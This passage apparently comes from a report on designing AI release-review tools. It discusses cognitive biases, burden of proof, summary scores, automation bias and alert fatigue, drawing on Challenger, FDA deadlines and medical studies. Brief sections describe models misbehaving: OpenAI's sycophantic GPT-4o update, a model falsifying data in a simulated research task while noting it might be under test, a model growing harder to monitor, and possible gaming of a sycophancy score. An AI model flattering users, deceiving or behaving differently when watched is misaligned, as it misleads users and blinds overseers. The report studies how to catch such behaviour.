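Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting. People often confuse it with status-quo bias because doing nothing usually leaves things as they are. Xiao and colleagues treat the two as separate and cite some evidence that they operate independently. They also cite research in which people regretted a bad outcome more when it resulted from something they did.

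A launch schedule can separate the two biases. If the tool releases a model unless somebody objects, doing nothing changes which model the public uses. A reviewer who would hesitate to approve a doubtful model may find it easier to let it through by staying silent, because any harm would then feel less like their own doing. The table shows which way each bias would push a reviewer who treats the outcome shown on the screen as the status quo and worries mainly about a harmful release.

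| Status on the screen | If nobody acts | Status-quo bias favours | Omission bias favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not released" | No release | No release | No release |
| "Launch 12 March, on track" | No release | Release | No release |
| "Not released" | Release | No release | Release |
| "Launch 12 March, on track" | Release | Release | Release |

Requiring someone to approve each release gives some protection even when the launch has come to feel settled, because the reviewer still has to act to cause it. The protection is weaker if the approval feels like a formality that confirms a decision other people have made. Omission bias can also lead reviewers to ignore the harm of withholding a useful model.

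### Who has to prove what

The wording of the question also determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning because they feared that the rubber O-rings in the booster joints would not seal properly in the cold. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged this advice. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended the launch. A joint failed, and all seven crew members died.

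Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers in the discussion, told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, that the engineers had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. In a normal flight review, the contractor had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice-president who changed his recommendation, also testified that Thiokol had tried and failed to prove that the motor would not work. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

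The commission also found a pattern in the records that could have helped the engineers. Seals had been damaged on both warm and cold flights, so looking only at those flights showed no clear link with temperature. Including the flights without damage made the link much clearer. Of 21 launches at 61°F or above, only four showed heat damage to the seals, while every colder launch did. A review tool that lists only a candidate model's failures can hide a similar pattern. Reviewers also need to see how many tests of each kind the model passed.

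The investigators knew how the flight had ended, which can make earlier warnings look clearer than they were. The inquiry also can't separate the effects of the question and commercial pressure. Still, the testimony shows how the burden of proof can settle a decision. The engineers had grounds for doubt but no proof that the flight would fail, and under the rule they described, that meant a launch.

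A hypothetical group of 100 candidates, 90 fit and 10 unfit, shows how much the rule can matter. The tests give each candidate a clear pass, a clear fail or an unclear result.

| Test result | Fit candidates | Unfit candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pass | 63 | 2 |
| Unclear | 22.5 | 4 |
| Clear fail | 4.5 | 4 |

If the launch team must show that a candidate is fit, only clear passes go out, 63 of them fit and 2 unfit. If objectors must show that it is unfit, the unclear cases go out as well, and the totals rise to 85.5 fit models and 6 unfit ones. The false-approval rate rises from 20% to 60%, and the sound-approval rate from 70% to 95%. Putting the burden on objectors is worthwhile only if releasing an unfit model does less than about 5.6 times the harm of holding back a fit one. Further tests on the unclear cases could improve on both rules, but only if the schedule leaves time for them.

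Google DeepMind's safety-case requirement puts this burden on people who want to launch, while OpenAI's instruction to keep safety requests non-disruptive shifts some of it to people who want more evidence.

### Why people continue after bad news

A plan can also survive results that would have prevented it if they had come earlier. Psychologists call continuing to invest in a failing course of action escalation of commitment. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) studied it in *Stuck in the Past*, where business students and middle managers read about a company planning to sell a new truck valve with good early forecasts. Participants then learned that, two years after launch in the scenario, the valve had won a much smaller share of the market than expected because of a production fault that nobody could correct. Although the figures showed that the company would do better to stop and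 sell the equipment, 68 of the 130 people in the analysis chose to continue.

The researchers wanted to know whether people continued because they had made the launch decision themselves or because they had believed in the product from the start. Some participants decided on the launch and had a career stake in its success. Others gave their opinion anonymously while an imaginary boss decided, and then worked on a different project. The researchers measured everyone's beliefs before and after the bad news and fitted a model that can be written as:

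new rating of a market factor = a × new evidence + b × old rating of that factor + c × earlier overall optimism

A person can reasonably combine new evidence with an old rating of the same factor. Overall optimism about the product should add nothing, so c should be zero. But it was above zero for both market share and market growth, so people who had liked the product from the start rated the later results too favorably. Participants also gave a factor less weight when their rating of it fell, although nothing in the new information suggested that it had become less important.

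The equivalent in a release review would be a team that believes in its candidate, sees it fail a test and then decides the test was never very important. A tool can make this harder by recording each test's weight before anyone runs the test.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that early beliefs, more than personal involvement, drove the decision to continue. Their evidence on beliefs is stronger than their evidence against involvement. The effect of involvement was no longer significant once they accounted for people's updated beliefs, but the estimate fell only from 0.85 to 0.80 on the model's scale, while its uncertainty grew. Involvement may therefore still matter.

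Other research on personal responsibility is also mixed. Barry Staw's 1976 experiment found that people put more money into a failing choice when they had made it themselves. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tried to repeat this with 365 participants and found no escalation. Participants invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's result. A lab therefore can't assume that its launch teams will always stick with a failing candidate, or that changing who decides will help if they do.

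### Which remedies worked

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) tested five decision aids on senior executives who had to decide whether to drop a failing product. Giving the executives better information made little difference. Having them write their own stopping rule at launch did not help much either, and Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that some executives ignored the rule they had written.

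A stopping rule that the executives committed to in advance worked better, as did bringing in a new person to make the later decision. The new person did slightly better than the rule, but neither aid removed the bias completely. For a release review, this suggests that someone outside the launch team should set the thresholds, and that the tool should keep the original threshold visible if anyone changes it.

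If early beliefs cause the problem, bringing in a new reviewer may not solve it, because a newcomer who starts with the launch team's optimistic summary may form the same beliefs. Showing the newcomer the test results first would reduce this risk, although someone without the background may need more time to understand them.

The original decision-maker may sometimes be the better person to decide whether to continue. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented the first decision as a "real option", an investment that gives the chance to continue or stop later, when more is known. People given this framing took later bad news more seriously and were less likely to persist with a failing project. Keeping the same person was then an advantage. A launch plan could use this approach by stating its conditions from the start, for example "release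 in March if the cybersecurity tests stay below the agreed limit, otherwise hold". Holding the release after a bad result would then follow the plan instead of overturning it.

Stating in advance what would delay a launch may also protect the person who stops it. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments with 3,888 participants, in which people trusted decision-makers more when they persisted with a failing course of action. An executive who cancels an announced launch may therefore lose reputation even when cancelling is right. An article from Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business describes Dorison's later work with Ariella Kristal on a possible remedy, in which a leader publicly pledges beforehand to change course if a specific condition occurs. A lab that announces a launch together with the results that would delay it could later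 hold the model without breaking its word, but customers and competitors would learn more about its doubts.

### Decisions close to a deadline

Drug regulation gives some evidence of how deadlines affect careful experts. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has agreed review deadlines with the drug industry. By 2008 it aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, although it was not legally required to meet those targets, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

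Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined whether the deadlines affected safety. They used approval times for all the new kinds of drug molecule that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that the deadlines sped up approval but the agency approved many drugs "right up against the deadline". In the original analysis, 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later had safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs.

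The FDA challenged the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on American drug labels, but said many were also missing from the agency's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that, in the corrected analysis, 5% of 226 drugs not approved near a deadline had safety problems. The corrections changed the size of the difference, but drugs approved near a deadline still had a higher rate.

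Deadline pressure is one explanation for the difference, because reviewers who are short of time may accept answers they would otherwise question. But difficult drugs may also take longer to review, which would put more of them near the deadline even if the deadline didn't affect anyone's judgement. Drugs weren't randomly assigned to deadlines, so the comparison can't fully separate these explanations.

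The FDA's target was a date for a decision, which could have been a refusal, but approvals still clustered before it. Replacing "days to launch" with "days to decision" on a review screen might therefore reduce the pressure without removing it. Counting a hold as a decision that meets the deadline would also help, because a reviewer who needs more evidence wouldn't appear to be late.

### What to change, and what delay costs

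The decision form should use the question "Is there enough evidence to release this model?" rather than "Is there a reason to stop the launch?" With the first wording, missing evidence is a reason to delay the release. But a cautious reviewer could also indefinitely delay a model that is fit for release by asking for one more test, so reviewers who delay a release should have to state what evidence is missing and what result would be good enough.

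Thresholds should be in the tool before the results arrive, and any later change should require a written reason and a second person's agreement. Missing a threshold should block the release. Reviewers should still be free to hold a release that meets every threshold, because fixed thresholds can't cover problems that nobody foresaw, as OpenAI's sycophantic update showed. A faulty test will sometimes block a model that is fit for release, so the rule needs a way to make exceptions.

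The launch date should be on a separate planning page, and the decision screen should show the candidate as "not released". Hiding the date is easy, but the benefit is uncertain because senior reviewers will often know the date anyway. They also sometimes need it, for example to judge whether a test can finish in time. Delaying the announcement until after the review could help more, because there would be less of a plan to defend. However, customers would get less notice and the marketing team would have less time.

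All of these changes make it easier to hold a model, but holding one that is fit to release also does harm. KFF Health News reported that average FDA review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. When a drug works, approving it 14 months sooner can mean treating many patients who would otherwise have waited. Similarly, a new AI model may be better at refusing dangerous requests than the one it would replace, and every week of delay would then keep the more dangerous model in use.

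Reviewers should compare the candidate with the model that will stay in use if the launch is held, and the review form can show both models' test results side by side. They can also check their judgement by imagining that the candidate is already in use and asking whether the same evidence would justify going back to the older model. A reviewer who would keep whichever model was in place is probably showing status-quo bias, unless the expense, effort and risk of switching explain the preference. Comparing the two models takes extra work, especially when the older one hasn't been run on the newer tests.

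## Summary scores and recommended verdicts

Comparing a candidate with the model it would replace can involve hundreds of test results, more than anyone can keep in mind. A review tool can condense them into a summary score, a coloured status or a recommended verdict such as "ready to release". This saves time and can improve decisions. But whoever designs the summary decides which problems reviewers are likely to notice, usually before anyone has tested the candidate.

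### How many results become one score

The designer has to choose which tests count toward the summary score. A test that nobody ran can't lower the score, and a test that almost every model passes raises the average without helping anyone choose between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a public report on the model's testing, describes a standard set of requests for forbidden content on which recent models did almost perfectly. The results no longer showed whether a new model was safer than the last one, so OpenAI created a harder set.

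The scoring rule can also change which model looks better. HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, can reward long answers because they have more chances to meet the marking criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Without this adjustment, the older GPT-5.5 leads Astra by 58.4 to 56.9, but with it Astra leads by 58.3 to 56.5. The adjustment is sensible, but a reviewer who saw only the final figures wouldn't know that the ranking depends on it.

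Tests also differ in what happens after a bad result. On a blocking test, a bad result can stop a launch by itself. On a tracked test, staff monitor the results over time, and a bad one stops a launch only if somebody decides it should. In spring 2025, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception more to track progress than to block launches.

Averaging can hide a serious failure. Suppose a candidate scores 90 for mathematics and coding, 88 for chat, 92 for user preference and 94 for resisting malicious users. The average is 91. If the lab adds a test for flattery and the candidate scores 35, the average falls to about 80, which still clears a pass mark of 75. With a pass mark of 60 on each test, the flattery score would block the release.

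If every test can block a launch, a model that is fit to release is more likely to be blocked by mistake. For example, if each of 20 tests wrongly fails such a model 2% of the time, and these errors are independent, then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, of fit models will fail at least one test. A lab can reduce this by rerunning failed tests, or by letting only tests of severe harms block a launch. With the second option, someone has to judge the milder failures, so the screen still needs to show them.

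Even a well-chosen score can be less certain than it looks. OpenAI used an AI model to find factual errors in GPT-5's answers, and human checkers agreed with it on 75% of claims. When staff examined the disagreements, the AI checker had tended to find more of the real errors, so it may have been the better judge. Mistakes in running a test can also make scores wrong. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after launch because it had misconfigured the original tests.

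Summaries tend to drop the warnings that came with a result. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. In its contribution to the Astra card, Apollo therefore judged that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. A dashboard could accurately show "99.8% honest" for this task but omit Apollo's warning.

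### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched its flattering GPT-4o update because the test scores and user trial looked good, although some testers were uneasy. The company's account of the training shows why those results were weaker evidence than they seemed.

Developers train a model partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures. According to OpenAI, this update added another measure, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to answers. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

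The trial with users relied on similar information: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI had therefore trained the model to please users and then treated their approval as evidence that it was ready. A high rating could mean that the model was more useful or more flattering, and OpenAI couldn't tell which from the trial. Counting the ratings as an independent success in a summary would have counted the same preference twice.

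OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the company had no deployment test for it. The testers also described their concern mostly as a change in tone and style, and didn't use a term that would have connected it to a known risk.

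The company then asked whether it should withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". That wording required the testers' concerns to outweigh the scores. But the two were not really in conflict, because no score measured the behaviour that bothered the testers. It would have been better to ask whether any test could have detected that behaviour.

A summary score makes this mistake easy because an impression without a number can't be included in an average. A review tool can give testers a separate field, next to the scores, for concerns they can't yet measure, and require someone to answer each concern before approval. The answer might be a new test, a longer trial or an explanation of why the concern doesn't matter. This would delay some candidates that are fit for release over vague doubts, so the lab should set a time limit for investigating each concern.

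### Whether OpenAI's changes have lasted

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it could measure them only roughly. It would explicitly approve each model's behaviour before launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would also improve its tests, including its tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be small.

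OpenAI has kept its promise to measure sycophancy. On its test, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o model scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training. If the test scores answers in much the same way, some of the improvement may come from the model learning to score well, which is a milder version of the problem with thumbs-up ratings.

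OpenAI also tests for related harms. Its report on the version of GPT-5 that it launched on 3 October 2025 introduced tests for unhealthy emotional dependence and for mental-health conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, it simulated long conversations with difficult users, because some problems appear only after many exchanges. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *GPT 5.5* that such measures count violations of OpenAI's policy and don't show whether an answer helps or harms the user. A model could score well by avoiding forbidden statements and still respond badly to someone in distress.

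GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026). This suggests that more than one newer model was less sycophantic.

It is harder to tell whether a bad result is now more likely to stop a launch. The main GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests of threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. Researchers read the answers about sexual exploitation and judged the violations to be of low severity, and OpenAI then released the model and promised improvements. Reading the answers was a sensible response to a bad score, but the release shows that a decline on these tests did not block the launch by itself.

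Astra's review was stricter in some ways and looser in others. OpenAI introduced alignment tests that could block the model even from use inside the company. But it released Astra even though the model had become harder to monitor, meaning that its written reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI said it did so because Astra respected security and safety restrictions more often than its predecessor. An average of these two results might have shown no change, whereas the published card reports them separately, so readers can disagree with the tradeoff.

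None of these cases tests the most important promise, that testers' doubts can stop a launch even when the numbers look good. System cards are unlikely to contain an example because they describe models that a company has released. The best evidence would be a record of a launch put on hold because of such doubts.

### What a recommended verdict does to judgement

A review tool can recommend a decision as well as give a score. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake people make with such advice. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as approving an unfit candidate because the tool recommended release. An error of omission is missing a problem because the tool didn't point it out.

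Benk and Miller separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the evidence. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme connected some of them. One group worked without AI. Three groups saw the AI's yes-or-no answer, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but saw no recommended answer. The AI was right 70% of the time. Everyone did ten practice puzzles with feedback, then ten without.

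All three groups that saw a recommendation needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present. Compared with people who had no AI, their threshold was lower by 0.19 standard deviations with the answer alone, 0.34 with an added explanation and 0.21 with the exploration tools. If a person wrongly reports a theme in 20% of the puzzles that don't have one, a shift of 0.19 with no change in skill would raise that figure to about 26%, and a shift of 0.34 would raise it to about 31%. The person would also miss fewer real themes, which is why overall accuracy can stay about the same.

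People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge had no detectable effect on their threshold for saying "yes". However, the participants were members of the public, not trained professionals, and saying "yes" had no serious consequences.

Studies of doctors show larger effects. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether wrong advice harms doctors' reasoning when they are free to ignore it. Forty-four doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, which gave one group sound suggestions and the other suggestions with serious planted errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and those with the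 flawed version scored significantly lower.

Both groups had access to AI, so the trial doesn't show how either would have done without it. Part of the gap could come from the good advice helping one group. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another study, of 223 healthcare professionals, that had a baseline. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help.

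Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 residents (doctors in specialist training), the odds of automation bias were less than a tenth as high among residents at the higher level of training.

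This doesn't necessarily contradict Benk and Miller. A specialist may lower the evidence threshold as much as a novice and still reject more wrong advice, because the specialist sees more clearly that the evidence doesn't fit.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a milder effect among pathologists. Twenty-eight experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They did better overall with the AI, although some of the gain may have come from doing the task a second time. In about 7% of cases, a wrong AI estimate led someone to abandon a correct earlier judgement. A time limit didn't make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, which is a concern for release reviews held just before a planned launch.

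### When a verdict helps more than it harms

A recommendation that is usually right can improve decisions overall and still make the worst errors more likely. Suppose reviewers working alone stop 80% of unfit candidates. With a tool's advice, they stop 95% of the unfit candidates that the tool recommends holding, and 45% of those it recommends releasing. If the tool correctly identifies a share *a* of unfit candidates, the reviewers stop:

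0.95 × a + 0.45 × (1 − a)

This equals 80% when *a* is 0.70, so the advice makes reviewers better at stopping unfit candidates only if the tool recognises more than 70% of them. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether it does. If 90 of every 100 candidates are fit, a tool that always recommends release is right 90% of the time but recognises no unfit candidates. In this example, reviewers using it would stop only 45% of the unfit ones.

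A lab should therefore measure a verdict's accuracy separately for fit and unfit candidates before showing it to reviewers. That is difficult for a lab with few past failures. It could build test cases from earlier models with known faults, but good results on old faults don't show that the tool would detect a new one. A verdict based on the tests available for the GPT-4o update would probably have been favourable.

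### Showing more evidence without a verdict

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the evidence on an approval screen matters. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an AI agent to carry out actions such as sending a file. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set earlier. The violation was often not visible in the request itself, as when the recipient was acceptable but the file contained data the user had said not to share.

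The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four screens, none of which recommended a decision. The simplest gave a short description of the action, and the next added its exact details. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The last presented the same facts as the third but arranged them around the action's combined effect, with links to the events that supported each statement.

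The table includes rough figures for each group's skill (d') and evidence threshold (c), calculated with the standard formulas from the group's combined decisions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | d' | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 seconds |
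| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 seconds |

People with more evidence became better at recognising unsafe requests but also more willing to refuse, so approvals of sound requests fell by about six percentage points. Among 100 requests of which 10 were unsafe, people using the organised screen would approve about 3.1 fewer unsafe requests and 5.3 fewer sound ones than people using the short description. The organised screen is worthwhile if approving an unsafe request does more than about 1.7 times the harm of refusing a sound one.

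Most of the improvement came from adding evidence. Organising the evidence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it may have had no effect. It also seemed not to help with faults that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

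Hossain and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through social media and did not register their analysis in advance. Half of the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than most real reviews would contain, and people who rarely see a problem may become less watchful. Release reviewers also have much more to read than these volunteers did, so good organisation may matter more to them.

### Summaries written by AI

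Many labs could now ask a language model to read the test reports and write a one-page summary for the person who decides. Such a summary can point out connections that a score can't express, but it can also change the emphasis of its sources. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models it tested changed the framing of a text, for example from positive to neutral, in about 15% of their summaries, and one small model did so in 34.5%. Some of these models, such as GPT-3.5, are now old, so current ones may do better, but a lab should still check its summaries for changes in framing.

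Summaries can easily hide disagreement. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal et al., 2026) cites research on social media in which AI summaries made readers think that sharply divided discussions were balanced. A summary of a release review could do the same by turning one tester's strong objection and nine colleagues' mild approval into "testers were generally positive, with some concerns about tone".

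In an experiment, Wang and colleagues showed 278 people the seller's descriptions of four products, followed by an AI summary and customer reviews. About half of the participants saw the summary before the reviews, and the rest saw the reviews first. The researchers altered real Amazon summaries to make positive and negative versions. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after every stage.

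The order in which people read the summary and the reviews mattered most. In the study's statistical model, the summary moved people's opinion of a product about 0.89 points in the summary's direction when they read it before the reviews and 0.39 points when they read it after. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people followed the reviews more, even if they had read the summary first. They also said the reviews were more helpful, and they often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them.

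This gives a lab a reason to put the test results before the summary. But every participant in the experiment went through the customer reviews, while a busy executive might read only the summary. Placing the summary second would then have little effect unless the executive had to look at the main results first. Buying a camera or a dog lead for a friend is also a much simpler decision than releasing a model, and specialists may already have opinions that a summary can't easily change.

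Each claim in an AI-written summary should link to the result behind it, and the tool should quote testers' objections word for word. The candidate model shouldn't write the summary, since a fault in the model could also affect its report on itself. These measures make the page longer, and someone still has to follow the links to check the claims.

### Which remedies work

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to help the people who oversee them "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this requirement neglects the system's design and the setting where people use it. The trial in Pakistan supports their concern, because wrong advice affected its doctors even though they had taken a course on AI. Changing the tool itself is more promising than raising awareness.

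One such change is to have reviewers record a judgement before they see the verdict. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance on AI, but people can still change their minds after seeing the AI's answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants in an experiment on financial decisions gave their own answer and then saw an AI's advice. In the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a different option from the one the participant had chosen. Among participants who always received advice, those who didn't consider themselves experts changed 73.4% of their answers to match it, compared with 38.2% for self-rated experts.

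The advice in that experiment was always sound, so following it was reasonable. The experts' lower figure shows the opposite risk, that confident people may keep their own answer when the advice is better. A reviewer who has written "hold" may defend that judgement against good evidence that the model is fit to deploy. The tool should label the first judgement provisional and make it easy to revise.

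Recording both judgements also lets a lab measure the verdict's influence. Researchers use a figure called the weight of advice, which Rosbach and colleagues give as:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

If a reviewer first puts the chance of a serious fault at 40%, the tool then shows 10%, and the reviewer settles on 25%, the weight given to the tool's advice is (25 − 40) ÷ (10 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Across many studies, people give advice a weight of about 0.3. A high weight isn't a problem if the tool is reliable, so the lab should look most closely at cases where the advice later proved wrong. Recording a first judgement adds a step to every review, and reviewers who are short of time may fill it in without much thought.

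Some evidence supports leaving out the verdict altogether. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored evidence without a recommendation kept about the same threshold as those who had no AI. They took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. A similar increase in time is usually acceptable in a release review, unless the reviewers have dozens of minor updates to get through.

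Keeping the verdict and adding evidence is less reliable. In *AI Knows Best* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged tutoring decisions with AI labels. When the label alone was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. Highlighting the relevant evidence in the text did not notably change over-reliance. Results for written explanations vary. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 study of radiologists in which step-by-step reasoning gave the best performance, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

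Part of the difference may come from how easily people can check what they read. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A review tool should therefore let people open the answers behind a score with one click, and disagreeing with a verdict should take no more work than accepting it.

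A summary should show missing evidence as missing. If a lab planned 20 tests but ran only 18, and the candidate passed all 18, "100% passed" is true but misleading, and "18 passed, 2 not run" is better. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing such gaps, although their experiment didn't test this feature separately. This method reveals a missing result only if the item is on the lab's list. If OpenAI had built its list from the Model Spec instead of from its existing tests, the list would have included a row for sycophancy with no result. A long list will always have some empty rows, so the lab also has to decide which of them should block a launch.

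A tool can also withhold its recommendation when the evidence is weak. In the experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, some participants used an AI that occasionally displayed "No advice available". Self-rated experts later accepted 53.3% of its recommendations, compared with 38.2% among those whose AI always gave advice. Participants who didn't rate themselves as experts accepted slightly fewer from the selective AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers chose at random when to withhold advice, so withholding it didn't make the AI more accurate. Specialists may therefore trust a selective tool more even when it is no more accurate, and a lab should check that withholding some verdicts makes the remaining ones more reliable.

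A more cautious design gives a verdict only when a candidate fails a blocking test, and otherwise shows just the results. This removes the recommendation to release, the verdict that could lead a reviewer to approve an unfit model. Reviewers might still take the lack of a verdict as approval, which would be an error of omission. The tool can make this less likely by displaying "no blocking test failed" next to a list of what nobody has tested.

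## Warnings, overrides and repeated approvals

A review tool that gives no verdict still has to warn reviewers about results that look bad, for example with a red row in a table or a message they must close before approving. Warnings do harm when there are many, although adding one seems harmless because a reviewer can ignore it if it is irrelevant.

Suppose a lab runs 40 independent tests, and each wrongly flags 5% of fit candidates. A fit candidate passes all 40 with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so 87% of fit candidates show at least one warning. Suppose also that 10% of candidates are unfit and that 99% of those show a warning. The chance that a candidate with a warning is unfit is then:

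(0.10 × 0.99) ÷ (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.87) = 0.11

The warning raised the chance that the candidate was unfit from 10% to 11%. The reviewer would learn more from a clean result, which would lower the chance to about 1%, but only 12 in 100 candidates get one.

Counting the warnings does little to distinguish unfit candidates from fit ones. If each unfit candidate had a single fault that one test detected with a probability of 93%, and the other 39 tests gave false warnings at the usual rate, 99% of unfit candidates would show at least one warning. But they would have only 2.9 warnings on average, compared with 2.0 for fit candidates. Only about 4% of all warnings would point to a real fault.

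A lab can make warnings more informative by setting a stricter limit for them or by rerunning each failed test. The table is based on the assumptions that the stricter limit cuts each test's false-warning rate to 0.5% but lets the test detect only 80% of real faults, and that errors in a rerun are independent of errors in the first run.

| Rule for showing a warning | Fit candidates with a warning | Unfit candidates with a warning | Chance that a candidate with a warning is unfit |
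|---|---|---|---|
| One failed test | 87% | 99% | 11% |
| One failed test, stricter limit | 18% | 84% | 34% |
| Same test fails twice | 10% | 87% | 50% |

Both changes let more unfit candidates through without a warning. Repeating the tests works better in this example, but it takes more computing time and corrects only random errors, so a badly designed test will fail the same fit candidate twice. Real tests also aren't fully independent. Two tests that use the same AI grader, for instance, may give false warnings about the same candidates. Fewer fit candidates would then have a warning, but those that did would often have several.

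### How often people override warnings

Hospital software warns clinicians when a prescription might interact with another drug or cause an allergic reaction. Articles about alert fatigue often state that clinicians override 49% to 96% of such alerts. *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* traces this range to a 2006 systematic review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The figures are the lowest and highest rates among the studies in that review, so they don't describe a typical hospital.

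Some recent override rates are even higher. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 drug allergy alerts at a large hospital in Alabama in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Each alert listed the patient's recorded reaction to the drug, but prescribers overrode alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions almost as often (98.5%) as the others (98.9%). Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often knew when an alert was coming and gave a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the one the software had already selected.

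*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at another teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as "very severe".

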